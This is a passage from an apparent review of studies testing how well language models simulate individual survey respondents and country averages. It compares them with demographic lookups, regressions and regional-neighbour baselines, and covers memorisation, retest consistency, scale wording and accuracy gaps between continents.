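They split the human respondents in half, built the predictors from one half and tested everything on the other. The simplest predictor gives everyone the most common answer to the item. The demographic lookup gives the most common answer among people with the same background. If there are too few such people, it uses a broader group, which for the WVS is everyone in the same country, and then the whole sample. Two further predictors learn how background and answers are related: a logistic regression, which gives each attribute a weight, and a random forest,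 which combines 300 decision trees.

| Predictor | GSS, single answer | GSS, probabilities | WVS, single answer | WVS, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 50.9% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 58.9% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

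In the columns headed "probabilities", the model's guess is the most probable option, and invalid replies are left out. On the remaining replies, the lookup scored 58.6% to 58.9% on the GSS and 38.8% to 40.4% on the WVS.

No language model beat the lookup on the American items. Sonnet came closest when it gave probabilities, effectively tying the lookup with a score 0.1 points lower (95% confidence interval from 2.8 points below to 2.2 above). Llama-3.1-8B did clearly worse than the lookup, as did Sonnet when it gave single answers. The logistic regression reached 62.2%, so the profiles held information that none of the language models used. The random forest, though more complicated, scored only 58.3%.

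On the WVS items, every model lost by 11 to 22 points. Given the number of answer options, blind guessing would get about 39% of the GSS items and 15% of the WVS items right. With single answers, Haiku and the small Llama were only two or three points better than blind guessing at predicting people's values.

Exact matching is strict on ten-point scales, so Chen and colleagues also gave partial credit for near misses. Sonnet's single answers missed by 1.84 points on average and the lookup's by 1.74. The lookup still did better, but the gap looks much smaller than the 15-percentage-point gap in exact matches. If anything, this comparison favours Sonnet, because the lookup returns the group's most common answer, which is the best guess when only exact matches count. A lookup that returned the group's median answer would have missed by less.

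They also scored the full set of probabilities. One measure, the log-loss, depends on how much probability a predictor gave to the answer the person actually chose. On the WVS items it was 1.88 for Sonnet and 1.85 for the lookup, which corresponds to a typical probability for the true answer of about 15.3% from Sonnet and 15.7% from the lookup. The Brier score, which is based on squared errors, shows a wider gap, with 0.81 for Sonnet and 0.74 for the lookup (lower is better). No model does better than the lookup on any measure, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure.

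The lookup has an advantage because it draws on tens of thousands of people's real answers to the same items, while the language model gets none. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, a study of 64,000 people in 64 countries. They note that a regression estimates relationships from survey data, whereas a language model has only the individual's characteristics to go on. A researcher with no survey can't build a lookup table, so for them a model that ties with the lookup on American attitudes would be a useful substitute for a survey.

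But the tie comes from a country that models have a lot of information about, on much-discussed subjects such as abortion and the death penalty. The WVS results show that the tie doesn't hold for values around the world. Part of the lookup table's advantage there probably comes from having data on how each country answered, which is information about national averages more than about individuals. When a good survey exists, the table is the better way to fill in a missing answer, and it is also much cheaper to run. Chen and colleagues suspect that models match each profile to a stereotyped typical answer, which would fit their finding that models exaggerate the differences between groups.

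### Do the answers add up to a person?

All these scores treat one question at a time. If half the population says yes to two yes-or-no questions and the other half says no to both, a simulation that answers each question with a separate coin toss gets both answer distributions exactly right. But half of its simulated respondents say yes to one question and no to the other, which nobody in the population does.

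Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, published in October, tested for this problem with 100 questions from the American part of the WVS and 100 from the 2024 round of the ANES, the survey of American voters. They treated each respondent's 100 answers as a single profile and defined the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. For every real person, they found the nearest simulated person. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, is

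RCG = *d*₉₅(humans → simulated) / *d*₉₅(humans → other humans)

where *d*₉₅ is the distance within which 95% of the humans find their nearest neighbour. A value of 1 means that the simulated people are as close to the real ones as a second sample of real people would be. A value of 1.27 means that the people who are hardest to cover are 27% further from their nearest simulated neighbour than from their nearest human one.

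| Source of respondents | RCG, WVS | RCG, ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with links between pairs of items | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six language models did worse than drawing each answer separately, a method that can produce a respondent who is devout on one item and atheist on the next. The six included two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the ANES, the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did very slightly better than the separate draws, as did GPT-5.4-nano when it reasoned at length. No language model matched the statistical model that links pairs of items in any setting that the researchers tried.

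The language models seem to capture some of the relationships between answers. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers so that every item had the right shares, the models' RCG on the WVS fell to between 1.13 and 1.15, just below that of the separate draws. Much of the models' error therefore came from getting the shares wrong. The statistical methods also had an advantage, because the researchers fitted them to the same groups of people they were scored against. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore treat them as reference points, not direct competitors.

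The models failed in two ways. Llama-3.3-70B's simulated people clustered around typical profiles and left unusual people uncovered, which is consistent with the concentrated answers Wang and colleagues saw from the same model. On the ANES, GPT-5.4-nano and two open models instead produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Simulating more people didn't solve the problem. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three open models still had an RCG of 1.09 to 1.13 on the WVS, while the separate draws had reached 1.00. If the trend continued, the models would need at least half a million simulated people to cover those 100. The evidence is from the United States only, so we can't infer from it how well models cover people elsewhere.

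### How consistent are people themselves?

People who take the same survey twice don't always give the same answers, so even a perfect copy of a person would not score 100%. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 American adults answer 177 GSS questions twice, about two weeks apart. On the questions used for scoring, people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time.

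Each participant had also spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life. In the paper's November 2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the survey answers from different amounts of this information. It never saw the answer it had to predict. The last column divides each score by the 79.5% that people achieved themselves.

| Information about the person | Individual accuracy | Relative to people's own consistency |
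|---|---|---|
| Demographic attributes | 60.4% | 76% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answer two weeks earlier | 79.5% | 100% |

The score from demographic attributes is the one to compare with Chen and colleagues' results, and it suggests that a much stronger model is still not much better at this task. The two studies used different items, so a gap of a point or two between them means little. Park and colleagues also simulated a generic American, giving the model no information about the person. In a check on 200 participants, the answers from demographic prompts matched the generic American's 75% of the time and the actual person's only 61% of the time.

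Giving the model more information about the person made a far bigger difference than model size or reasoning did in SocioBench. The interviews stated the answer outright for about one item in ten and gave grounds to infer it for about four in ten. Park and colleagues had already removed 27 survey items that were too close to an interview question. With only a random fifth of the interview, the model still scored 67.1%. The low scores in other studies seem to reflect how little a demographic profile contains at least as much as any inability of the model to use it.

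*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% the study is known for is a relative score, calculated with the division in the last column, so it doesn't mean that the simulations gave the right answer 85% of the time. The corresponding score for demographic profiles was about 70%. Both numbers come from an earlier version of the study, which used GPT-4o. They can't be compared directly with the 38.5% on SocioBench, which is a raw score on different questions.

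People's own consistency is also not a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. If someone has an 88% chance of saying yes and a 12% chance of saying no on any given day, her answers on two days will agree 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" for her will be right 88% of the time. A simulation that varied its answers with the same probabilities would score 79%, so retest consistency is the right target for a faithful copy, but a model built only to predict can beat it. Park and colleagues got somewhat closer to the target with Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model that they trained on other participants' answers, which reached 75.2% from the interview and survey data.

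The target depends on how much time passes between the two rounds of answers and on who is answering. In the GSS's own panels, which question the same people two years apart, answers were less reliable on 108 of the 131 items that Park and colleagues could compare. Consistency also differed by 5.2 points between the most and least consistent political groups in their sample. Wang and colleagues have no second round of answers from the same people, so nobody knows how close 38.5% comes to the limit for SocioBench's items.

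Three of the paper's authors have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Have the models already seen the answers?

Survey archives and reports based on them are public, so language models may have been trained on them. A model might have learned published percentages, such as the share of Norwegians who believe in God. It might also have memorised rows from the data file, and only those rows would directly reveal one person's answer.

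Wang and colleagues have some indirect evidence. They ran Llama-3.3-70B on an older and a newer round of seven ISSP questionnaires.

| Domain | Older round | Newer round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 39.31% (2008) | 41.26% (2018) | +1.95 |
| Environment | 34.69% (2010) | 35.97% (2020) | +1.28 |
| Role of government | 37.91% (2006) | 39.19% (2016) | +1.28 |
| National identity | 39.41% (2003) | 38.19% (2013) | −1.22 |
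| Social inequality | 37.09% (2009) | 35.73% (2019) | −1.36 |
| Health and health care | 38.64% (2011) | 36.16% (2021) | −2.48 |
| Work orientations | 43.70% (2005) | 38.80% (2015) | −4.90 |
| Average | 38.68% | 37.90% | −0.78 |

If models relied heavily on memory, they should do better on the older rounds, which have had more time to spread across the internet. On average they did, but only by 0.78 points, and in three of the seven domains they did better on the newer rounds. The largest drop from older to newer rounds, on work, could just as well come from changes in the questionnaire or in the countries that took part.

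This is a weak test, however, because even the newest round took place in 2021, three years before Meta released the model. The model's training text could have included data from both the older and newer rounds, though the older data had been available for longer. A proper test would use a survey conducted after the training text ends.

The models' low accuracy is some evidence that they had not memorised the survey records. A model that had memorised an ISSP data file could use the identification number in SocioBench's prompt to find the matching row, but no model scored nearly as high as that would allow. Chen and colleagues, who used only GSS data from 2016 onwards to limit the risk of memorisation, argue that it would mainly help a model with overall percentages. GPT-3's election results fit this view. The 2020 election, the only one held after its training text ended, was its worst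 for predicting the national vote share but its best for predicting individual votes.

Park and colleagues' data allow a cleaner check because Claude Opus 5.5 is very unlikely to have seen them. The researchers collected the answers in the summer of 2024 and share them only with academic researchers on request. Given participants' demographic attributes, the model scored 60.4%, no lower than the models Chen and colleagues tested on public GSS records. The items and models differ, but there is no sign of the drop we would expect if recall of individual records had raised the earlier scores.

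## Do models reproduce a country's average better than a person's answer?

Models reproduce a country's average answer more closely than they reproduce individual people's answers. A model could get most individuals wrong and still get the average right, as long as its errors cancel out. Most uses of survey data don't depend on any one person's answer. A comparative researcher, for example, wants to know how much Finns trust their police on average, and whether Bulgarians trust theirs less. Most of the models' success with averages seems to come from the country's name in the prompt. In Europe, the average of neighbouring countries' survey results predicts a country's opinions better than the one model tested against it.

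### GlobalOpinionQA and the effect of naming a country

An early test across many countries came from the AI company Anthropic. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 of them from Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS. They put the questions to one of Anthropic's own assistants, which had learned mostly from English text and from the feedback of North Americans. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the options with the shares of a country's respondents who chose them. The similarity between a model and a country is the average over all *n* questions:

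*S* = (1/*n*) Σ (1 − JS distance)

This score is harsher than the "accuracy" of Jian and colleagues because it uses the JS distance. In the Sunday-shopping example, the model that was 30 percentage points off would score 0.70 here and 0.91 on their scale.

Durmus and colleagues asked the questions in three ways. When they named no country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked how someone from each of six countries would answer, the answers generally became most similar to that country's. When they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the answers did not become more similar to those of people who speak those languages. For example, the model's answers in Russian were still closer to Americans' answers than to Russians'. Poor translation is an unlikely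 reason, because native speakers rated samples of the translations at 4.6 or more out of 5.

The average similarity hides some large errors. One question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians and about 31% of Americans call it unacceptable. With no country in the prompt, the model gave that option 0.8%, about 30 points too low. With Russia in the prompt, it gave 73.9%, about 43 points too high. Its explanation was that Russians hold conservative views and that Orthodox Christianity forbids sex outside marriage. It gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it.

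Newer models show the same pattern. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 WVS questions to four models in seven languages, for 13 combinations of language and country. They measured each answer's distance from the real answer distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much closer it was than the model's answer to the plain question in English. Positive numbers in the table mean that the model's answers moved closer to the real ones.

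| Model | Language only | "The user is from …" | "Answer as a person from …" | "Predict how a person from … would answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language alone again made little or no difference. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, although Gemini gave no usable answer to 21% of those prompts. The improvements look small compared with the remaining distances, which were 0.27 to 0.29 with the prediction prompt. Part of that distance is unavoidable because each model gave only one answer per question. If 60% of people in a country say yes and 40% say no, even the best single answer is 0.4 away from the distribution.

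### Thirty countries and a misleading correlation

Comparative researchers most often need to know whether a model puts countries in the right order on a particular item, which similarity scores don't measure. Wang's 2026 study tested such rankings using the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, with 30 countries and 42 items on subjects such as trust, immigration, health and happiness. Wang drew 685 respondents at random from each country, the number available in the smallest national sample. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered every item for each respondent, which took 863,100 prompts for each combination of model and framing. The figures below are for Qwen in the first-person framing unless stated otherwise.

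Wang averaged the real answers and the simulated answers separately for each country and item, which gives 1,260 pairs of averages. Their correlation is 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none. This high correlation is almost no evidence that the simulation works, as an invented example with two countries shows.

| Item | Country A, people | Country A, model | Country B, people | Country B, model |
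|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the police (0 to 10) | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Difficulty living on household income (1 to 4) | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The model gets both comparisons backwards. It predicts that people in A trust their police less than people in B do, and find it harder to live on their income. Yet the correlation across the four pairs is 0.84, only because both the survey answers and the model's answers are higher on a scale that goes up to 10 than on one that stops at 4.

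Calculating the correlation across the 30 countries separately for each item avoids this problem. The median of these 42 correlations is 0.44. Twenty exceed 0.5 and nine exceed 0.7, with those for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system all near 0.80. Eleven are negative, so the model tends to rank the countries in reverse on those items. Llama's median is lower, at 0.35. Sampling error in the survey can't account for much of the mismatch between the models and the survey, because when Wang randomly split the real respondents in half, the two halves' country averages typically correlated at 0.98.

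### What the country's name contributes

A simulation could get country differences right because the model has learned how attitudes depend on traits such as age, schooling and income, or because it responds to the country's name. In the first case, a country with more old or poor people would come out differently even if the profile didn't name the country. Wang separated the two explanations by changing what the profile contained.

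| Profile | Median correlation per item |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and year of birth | −0.03 |
| Country alone | 0.52 |
| Gender, age, year of birth and country | 0.52 |
| All 20 variables | 0.44 |
| All variables except region | 0.42 |
| All variables except region and country | 0.34 |

Three basic demographic facts give no information about how countries differ. Adding the country's name raises the median to 0.52, and prompts that name the country without describing a person do just as well. The full profile, which adds 16 more facts about each respondent, does slightly worse, at 0.44. That gap is not much more than noise, since two identical runs of the same prompts typically differ by 0.06 on an item, but the extra facts don't bring the improvement one would expect.

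Some of those facts made the ranking worse. The correlations fell when Wang added political views or social and economic background to the short profile. Household income accounted for nearly all of the drop from the economic details, and including it made results worse even for the items about income.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret, since the model still reached 0.34 without being told the country. The 18 other facts in each profile give clues to the country. Wang trained a simple classifier to guess the country from such profiles, and it was right 28.7% of the time, against 3.3% for always guessing the same country. It relied mostly on how the survey's codes describe schooling, marital status and work. The model may have picked up the same clues or used the real relation between background and attitudes, and the experiment can't separate the two.

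Wang also replaced the country in every respondent's profile with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. On the 29 items whose numbers run in the expected direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real country was 0.56 with the true name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The typical item lost 0.10 compared with no name, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.14. So the model does respond to which country is named. But the answers it gave under a wrong country name matched that country hardly any better than they matched the respondents' real one.

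Wang's explanation is that the model attaches a single expectation to each country's name and doesn't adjust it for the respondent's details. That fits most of these results but leaves open where the expectation comes from. The model may have learned it from published survey results, from what people write about a country, or from stereotypes, and any of these would produce much the same ranking. Models also tended to do best on the items where countries actually differ most, which would happen with all three sources.

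### A scale with no words on it

Scales that run against the wording of the question caused ten of the eleven backwards rankings. Thirteen of the 42 items have such scales. One asks whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where 1 means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly". People taking the survey see these labels on a card, but the prompt gave the model only the line "Scale: 1-5". If a model takes 5 to be the most favourable answer, it will give its highest numbers to the most tolerant countries and so rank the countries backwards. The correlation on this item was −0.82, about as far from zero as the correlation on the best item in the study.

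To test this explanation, Wang ran 22 items with and without the country's name, and with and without words for the two ends of the scale. When the scale had only numbers, naming the country improved the ranking on ordinary items and worsened it on reversed ones. When the endpoints were in words, naming the country improved the ranking on all ten ordinary items and on eight of the ten reversed items in the main analysis. Wang had excluded two more reversed items from that analysis because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Llama showed the same pattern. With the full profile, Qwen's median correlation on these 22 items was 0.32 in a run with only numbers and 0.65 with the endpoints in words.

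That is a larger improvement than Wang achieved by adding any fact other than the country's name to the profile. The headline figure of 0.44 therefore reflects a flaw in the prompt as well as the limits of the model. A researcher who copied the survey's full wording would probably get a better ranking from the same model. The problem affects some benchmarks less than others. The WVS prompts that Chen and colleagues used, for example, explain both ends of the scale in the question.

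Writing out every option on the scale doesn't ensure accurate averages. *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (Geng, He and Trotta, 2024) tested several models on the same item about gay men and lesbians, with all five options written out, using respondents from Germany, Greece, Bulgaria and Italy. Given only sex, year of birth and country, GPT-3.5 came within 0.43 points of each country's average on the five-point scale. GPT-4o, a newer and generally more capable model, missed by 0.76 to 1.37 points. More detail did help GPT-4o in this case, as adding the respondent's occupation reduced its errors to a third of a point or less. Evidently, a prompt's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

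### The neighbours do better

How useful a correlation of 0.44 is depends on the alternatives. Wang compared the model with a method that needs no AI, which estimates a country's average by taking the mean of the other countries in its region. The scores below show how well each method ranks countries and how far its estimates are from each country's average, as a share of the scale's length.

| Method | Median correlation per item | Median error |
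|---|---|---|
| Qwen, full profile | 0.44 | 0.180 |
| Average of regional neighbours | 0.55 | 0.056 |
| Region and national income per person | 0.62 | 0.052 |

On a 0–10 scale, the model's typical error is 1.8 points and the neighbours' is about 0.6. The neighbours were more accurate on 41 of the 42 items. Wang ran this comparison with bare numbers in the prompt, so the misread scales must account for some of the model's error. They can't account for all of it, because the neighbours were also more accurate on nearly all the items with ordinary scales.

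The gap is smaller for ranking. The neighbours' correlation of 0.55 is within run-to-run noise of the 0.52 from a prompt with only the country's name, and a prompt that gives the endpoints in words might well beat the neighbours. The model's main weakness is the level of its answers, which were too high on average in all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. Correlation is unaffected by such a shift, but Lin's concordance coefficient, which penalises it, has a median of only 0.04.

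Much of the shift is the same in every country, so researchers could subtract it. Wang estimates that subtracting a constant from each item cuts the error by 54% to 64%, which would bring the median near the neighbours' 0.056. But finding the constant requires real survey data, and a researcher who has data for the region can use the neighbours directly. The model would be more useful for a country whose neighbours have not been surveyed. Europe is about the least likely place to find such a country because its survey coverage is dense.

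### Why a good ranking implies nothing about individuals

Within countries, the simulated answers had almost no relation to the real ones. Wang correlated the two across each country's respondents, item by item, and the highest median among the four combinations of model and framing was 0.028. For comparison, Wang used a regression with five facts that were also in the profile: age, gender, years of education, household income and left-right position. It reached 0.21. Squaring these correlations shows that the regression accounts for about 4% of the variation and the model for less than 0.1%.

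Even 0.21 is low, and the regression, like the demographic lookup, had the advantage of learning from real answers. But the gap is still large on items where background matters a lot. For people's feelings about their household income, the regression's correlation was 0.47 and the model's was −0.15. The misread scales probably explain some of that. On the 22 items in the wording experiment, describing the scale's endpoints in words raised the median within-country correlation from 0.01 to 0.08. No other change to the prompt improved this correlation.

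It may seem odd that answers so unrelated to individuals can add up to a fair ranking of countries. Suppose the model's answer for person *i* in country *c* is

answer = *m* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *m* is the country's true average, *b* is an error that the model makes for everyone in the country, and *e*ᵢ is an error specific to that answer. Averaged over *n* people, the specific errors shrink to a typical size of σ/√*n*, where σ is their standard deviation. If they are typically two points on a scale from 0 to 10, then with 685 people they shrink to 2/√685, or less than 0.1 points. The shared error *b* doesn't shrink at all, however many people one simulates.

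A program could reproduce country averages almost perfectly while ignoring everything about a person except their country. For every Finn, it would return the Finnish average plus a random number, and it would do the same for other countries. Its within-country correlation would be zero. Qwen is close to such a program, but with rather inaccurate averages. When Wang reran the prompts, 95% of the variation among the model's answers within a country was random variation between runs, so the simulated Finns differ mostly by chance rather than because of their profiles.

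The reverse can also happen. A model might tell trusting Finns from distrustful ones and still place Finland as a whole below Bulgaria, if its shared error differs between the two countries. Matching a country's averages is therefore not evidence of predicting its individuals, or vice versa, and in Wang's data the two didn't go together. Across the 30 countries, how well the simulated averages fit the real ones correlated at −0.21 with success at the individual level. Switzerland had one of the best fits for its averages (0.91) but a within-country correlation of only 0.014, while Israel had a fit of 0.75 and a within-country correlation of 0.077. The country scores in this comparison mix items with different scales, the same flaw as in the pooled 0.82, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. But it gives no sign that models predict individuals better in countries whose averages they match.

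The study's main limit is the small size of its two models, which date from 2024 and have only seven or eight billion parameters. The prompts were also in English and left out the names of political parties. Larger models might well rank countries better and benefit more from a respondent's profile. Chen and colleagues tested bigger models on the WVS, but their accuracy figures can't show how much a profile helps, since some of that accuracy comes from knowing the respondent's country. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) lists opinion surveys among the areas where even the best current models are not accurate enough, but the studies it cites for this are from 2023 to 2025.

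### Asking for the distribution

An average doesn't show how opinion is divided, so Chen and colleagues compared whole answer distributions, using both of their prompt formats. The table gives the JS divergence from the human distribution, where lower values mean a closer match.

| Model | GSS, single answers | GSS, probabilities | WVS, single answers | WVS, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
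| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

Every model came much closer when it stated probabilities. The small Llama's figures in those columns, and Haiku's for the WVS, exclude their many unusable replies. Chen and colleagues chose respondents to cover certain groups, not at random, but weighting each group by its true share of the population hardly changed the results.

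The description of the best GSS results as essentially the human distribution is too generous. If people divide evenly on a yes-or-no item, a model that predicts a 62–38 split has a JS divergence of about 0.011, and one that predicts 72–28 has 0.037. Even the first model is off by 12 points, which would be a large error for a poll. On items with ten options, the same divergence can come from smaller errors on each option, so the WVS figures are somewhat better than this comparison suggests.

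Chen and colleagues also pooled the WVS answers from all 63 countries before comparing them, so their figures don't measure how well a model reproduces any particular country's answers. A model could overstate how religious Swedes are and understate how religious Egyptians are, and still get a low score.

With single answers, Llama-3.1-8B, the least capable model, had the lowest divergence in both surveys, although it got fewer individuals right than any other model on the GSS and was within a point of the worst on the WVS. Its mistakes presumably scattered its answers over more options, bringing their spread closer to that of real people. The trade-off also appears when only the prompt changes. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that changes that improve this agreement can make the distribution fit worse.

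### From describing opinion to predicting how it changes

Governments and campaigners often want to know how an action would change public opinion. In *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether models that describe current attitudes well can also predict such changes. They used an experiment in which researchers had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries either to a control group or to one of 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change, such as reading that 99% of climate scientists agree or writing a letter to a child who will read it in 25 years. Li and Ji gave three models each participant's profile and any text the participant had seen. The models predicted the participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees the participant would earn in an online task.

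The effect of an intervention is the treated group's average minus the control group's. Suppose real support for a policy averages 70 points without a message and 72 with it, an effect of 2 points. A model that predicts 76 and 78 is six points too high in both groups but gets the effect right. A model that predicts 70 and 79 is right about the control group, the only prediction that could be checked against an ordinary survey, but overestimates the effect by seven points.

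The models described attitudes fairly well. Their country averages for belief and policy support were off by less than nine points out of 100, and in some cases by less than one, but they ranked the countries only moderately well (correlations of 0.29 to 0.39). They predicted individuals' answers nearly as well as a linear regression did, but their errors on the effects were about twice as large.

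| Average error, points out of 100 | Individual answers | Effects of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 23.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.3 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.5 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.1 | 9.1 |

Some of this error comes from the experiment rather than the models. With 62 countries and 12 conditions, there are only about 80 people per condition in each country. If their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the measured effect in one country has a standard error of about four points, and even a model that predicted the true effects exactly would appear to be wrong by about three points on average. The regression also had an advantage, because Li and Ji fitted it to real responses to each intervention, but it shows that a much smaller error was possible.

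The models overestimated some interventions far more than others. GPT-4o-mini exaggerated the effect on belief by 10 points on average for interventions that rely on imagination or emotion, such as writing the letter, but by only about three points for those that appeal to social norms or group values. Li and Ji suggest that an argument persuades through its text, which a model can process, while writing a letter affects people through the experience itself.

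Their other explanation is that models make people's answers too consistent. Belief in climate change and earning trees correlated at only 0.11 among the real participants, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. That may be part of the reason, but one of their results is evidence against it. When they had the model first work out each person's values and norms and then predict the answers, the correlation rose to 0.75, yet the errors on the effects fell by about a third or more in all three models.

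Matching survey answers more closely didn't reliably make the models better at predicting experimental effects. Giving the models the real answers of six similar people from the same country and condition raised GPT-4o-mini's country-ranking correlation from 0.39 to 0.65, but it also increased Claude's error on the effects for tree-earning from 8 points to 44. In a second experiment, covering 12 countries, this prompt had the smallest error for individuals (21.1 points) and an error of 19.3 on the effects. The prompt that asked about values first had the largest error for individuals (29.7) but the smallest on the effects (4.3), so choosing between the two by their fit to survey answers would have favored the one that predicted the effects less accurately.

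The two kinds of accuracy also occurred in mostly different countries. Of the ten countries with the smallest errors for individuals, only Chile, China and Portugal were also among the ten with the smallest errors on effects. Random error in the measured effects would weaken any such relation, so the true overlap may be greater. All three models were lightweight versions, well behind the best available when the study appeared in April 2026, and Li and Ji leave open whether larger ones would do better.

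## Which countries and groups do models simulate worst?

Models usually simulate people in Africa and the Middle East less accurately than people in Europe, North America and Australia. The gap in accuracy exceeds ten percentage points on some topics and disappears on others. Within one country, the gaps between women and men or between young and old tend to be smaller, and studies disagree about which group models simulate more accurately. All the models in these comparisons were released between 2023 and 2025.

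### Africa and Europe in SocioBench

Wang and colleagues split the individual accuracy of seven models by the respondents' continent. The table gives the scores of two of these models for Africa and Europe on eight of the ten topics.

| Topic | GPT-4o, Africa | GPT-4o, Europe | Llama-3.3-70B, Africa | Llama-3.3-70B, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 34.4% | 42.5% | 31.7% | 42.7% |
| Social inequality | 29.6% | 37.8% | 26.4% | 37.1% |
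| Health and health care | 30.2% | 36.2% | 30.2% | 36.7% |
| Role of government | 36.5% | 41.1% | 36.1% | 40.6% |
| Citizenship | 40.6% | 45.0% | 41.6% | 44.9% |
| Environment | 34.8% | 37.6% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Family and changing gender roles | 38.3% | 40.6% | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| Social networks | 37.4% | 36.6% | 35.9% | 36.6% |

Both models have their widest gaps on religion and social inequality. On religion, all seven models did worse on Africans than on Europeans, by 8 to 12 points. On social inequality, Llama-3.3-70B matched 26.4% of Africans' answers, only about six points more than blind guessing would. Wang and colleagues tested the differences between continents on these two topics and found them highly significant for every model. But they chose these two topics for the test, and the gaps on the other topics are smaller.

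Llama-3.3-70B simulated Africans' answers slightly better than Europeans' on questions about the environment and family life. GPT-4o also did slightly better for Africans on questions about social networks, where Qwen3-32B matched 39.3% of Africans' answers and 34.7% of Europeans'.

Africa isn't always the continent with the lowest score. GPT-4o did as badly on South Americans' answers about religion (34.3%) as on Africans', and South America was its worst continent on social networks (33.4%). On health, it scored 31.0% for North America and 35.1% for Asia. Its best scores were often for Oceania, including 48.2% on citizenship and 44.0% on family.

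A shortage of training text by and about Africans could explain the scores on religion, but not why the same models do as well on Africans as on Europeans when the topic is social networks. Perhaps African and European answers differ more on religion and inequality than on social networks, so a model that treats everyone as European simulates Africans less accurately on those two topics. The published scores are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and Africa's averages rest on very few people (15 or 16 South Africans in the citizenship data).

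GPT-4o's accuracy also varies a lot between individuals on the same continent. On religion, the standard deviation across individuals was 8.6 points among Europeans and 10.6 among Africans, while the two averages differed by 8.1 points. GPT-4o therefore matched many Africans better than it matched many Europeans.

### Fifty-nine countries and an index of evenness

In a study that *Computational Linguistics* accepted in July 2026, Jian and colleagues compared individual countries. They call how evenly a model's accuracy is spread across countries, whatever its average, "representational equality". A model can give different answers for different countries and still meet this standard if it is about equally accurate for each.

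The study used 160 World Values Survey questions asked in all 59 countries. Each of its 2,420 groups combines a country with two of four attributes (sex, age, education and income), for example women aged 18 to 24 in Ethiopia. A group needed more than ten respondents, and each country has 34 to 47 groups. The prompt described the group in English, in the second person, and gave three worked examples on the sum 1+1 to teach the model to answer with a single letter.

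The researchers chose countries as their unit partly because country makes the biggest difference to people's real answers. The average JS divergence was 0.478 between the answers of groups that differed only in country, 0.27 to 0.29 for groups that differed only in age, education or income, and 0.21 for groups that differed only in sex. Some of each figure is noise from small groups.

To score a country, Jian and colleagues averaged accuracy (1 minus the JS divergence) over its items and groups, giving equal weight to each of 11 subject areas. Their main equality index then divides the standard deviation of the countries' scores by their mean:

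index = σ / μ

An index of 0 means that the model is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose three models have the following accuracy in three invented countries.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Mean | Standard deviation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| Model 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.033 | 0.065 |
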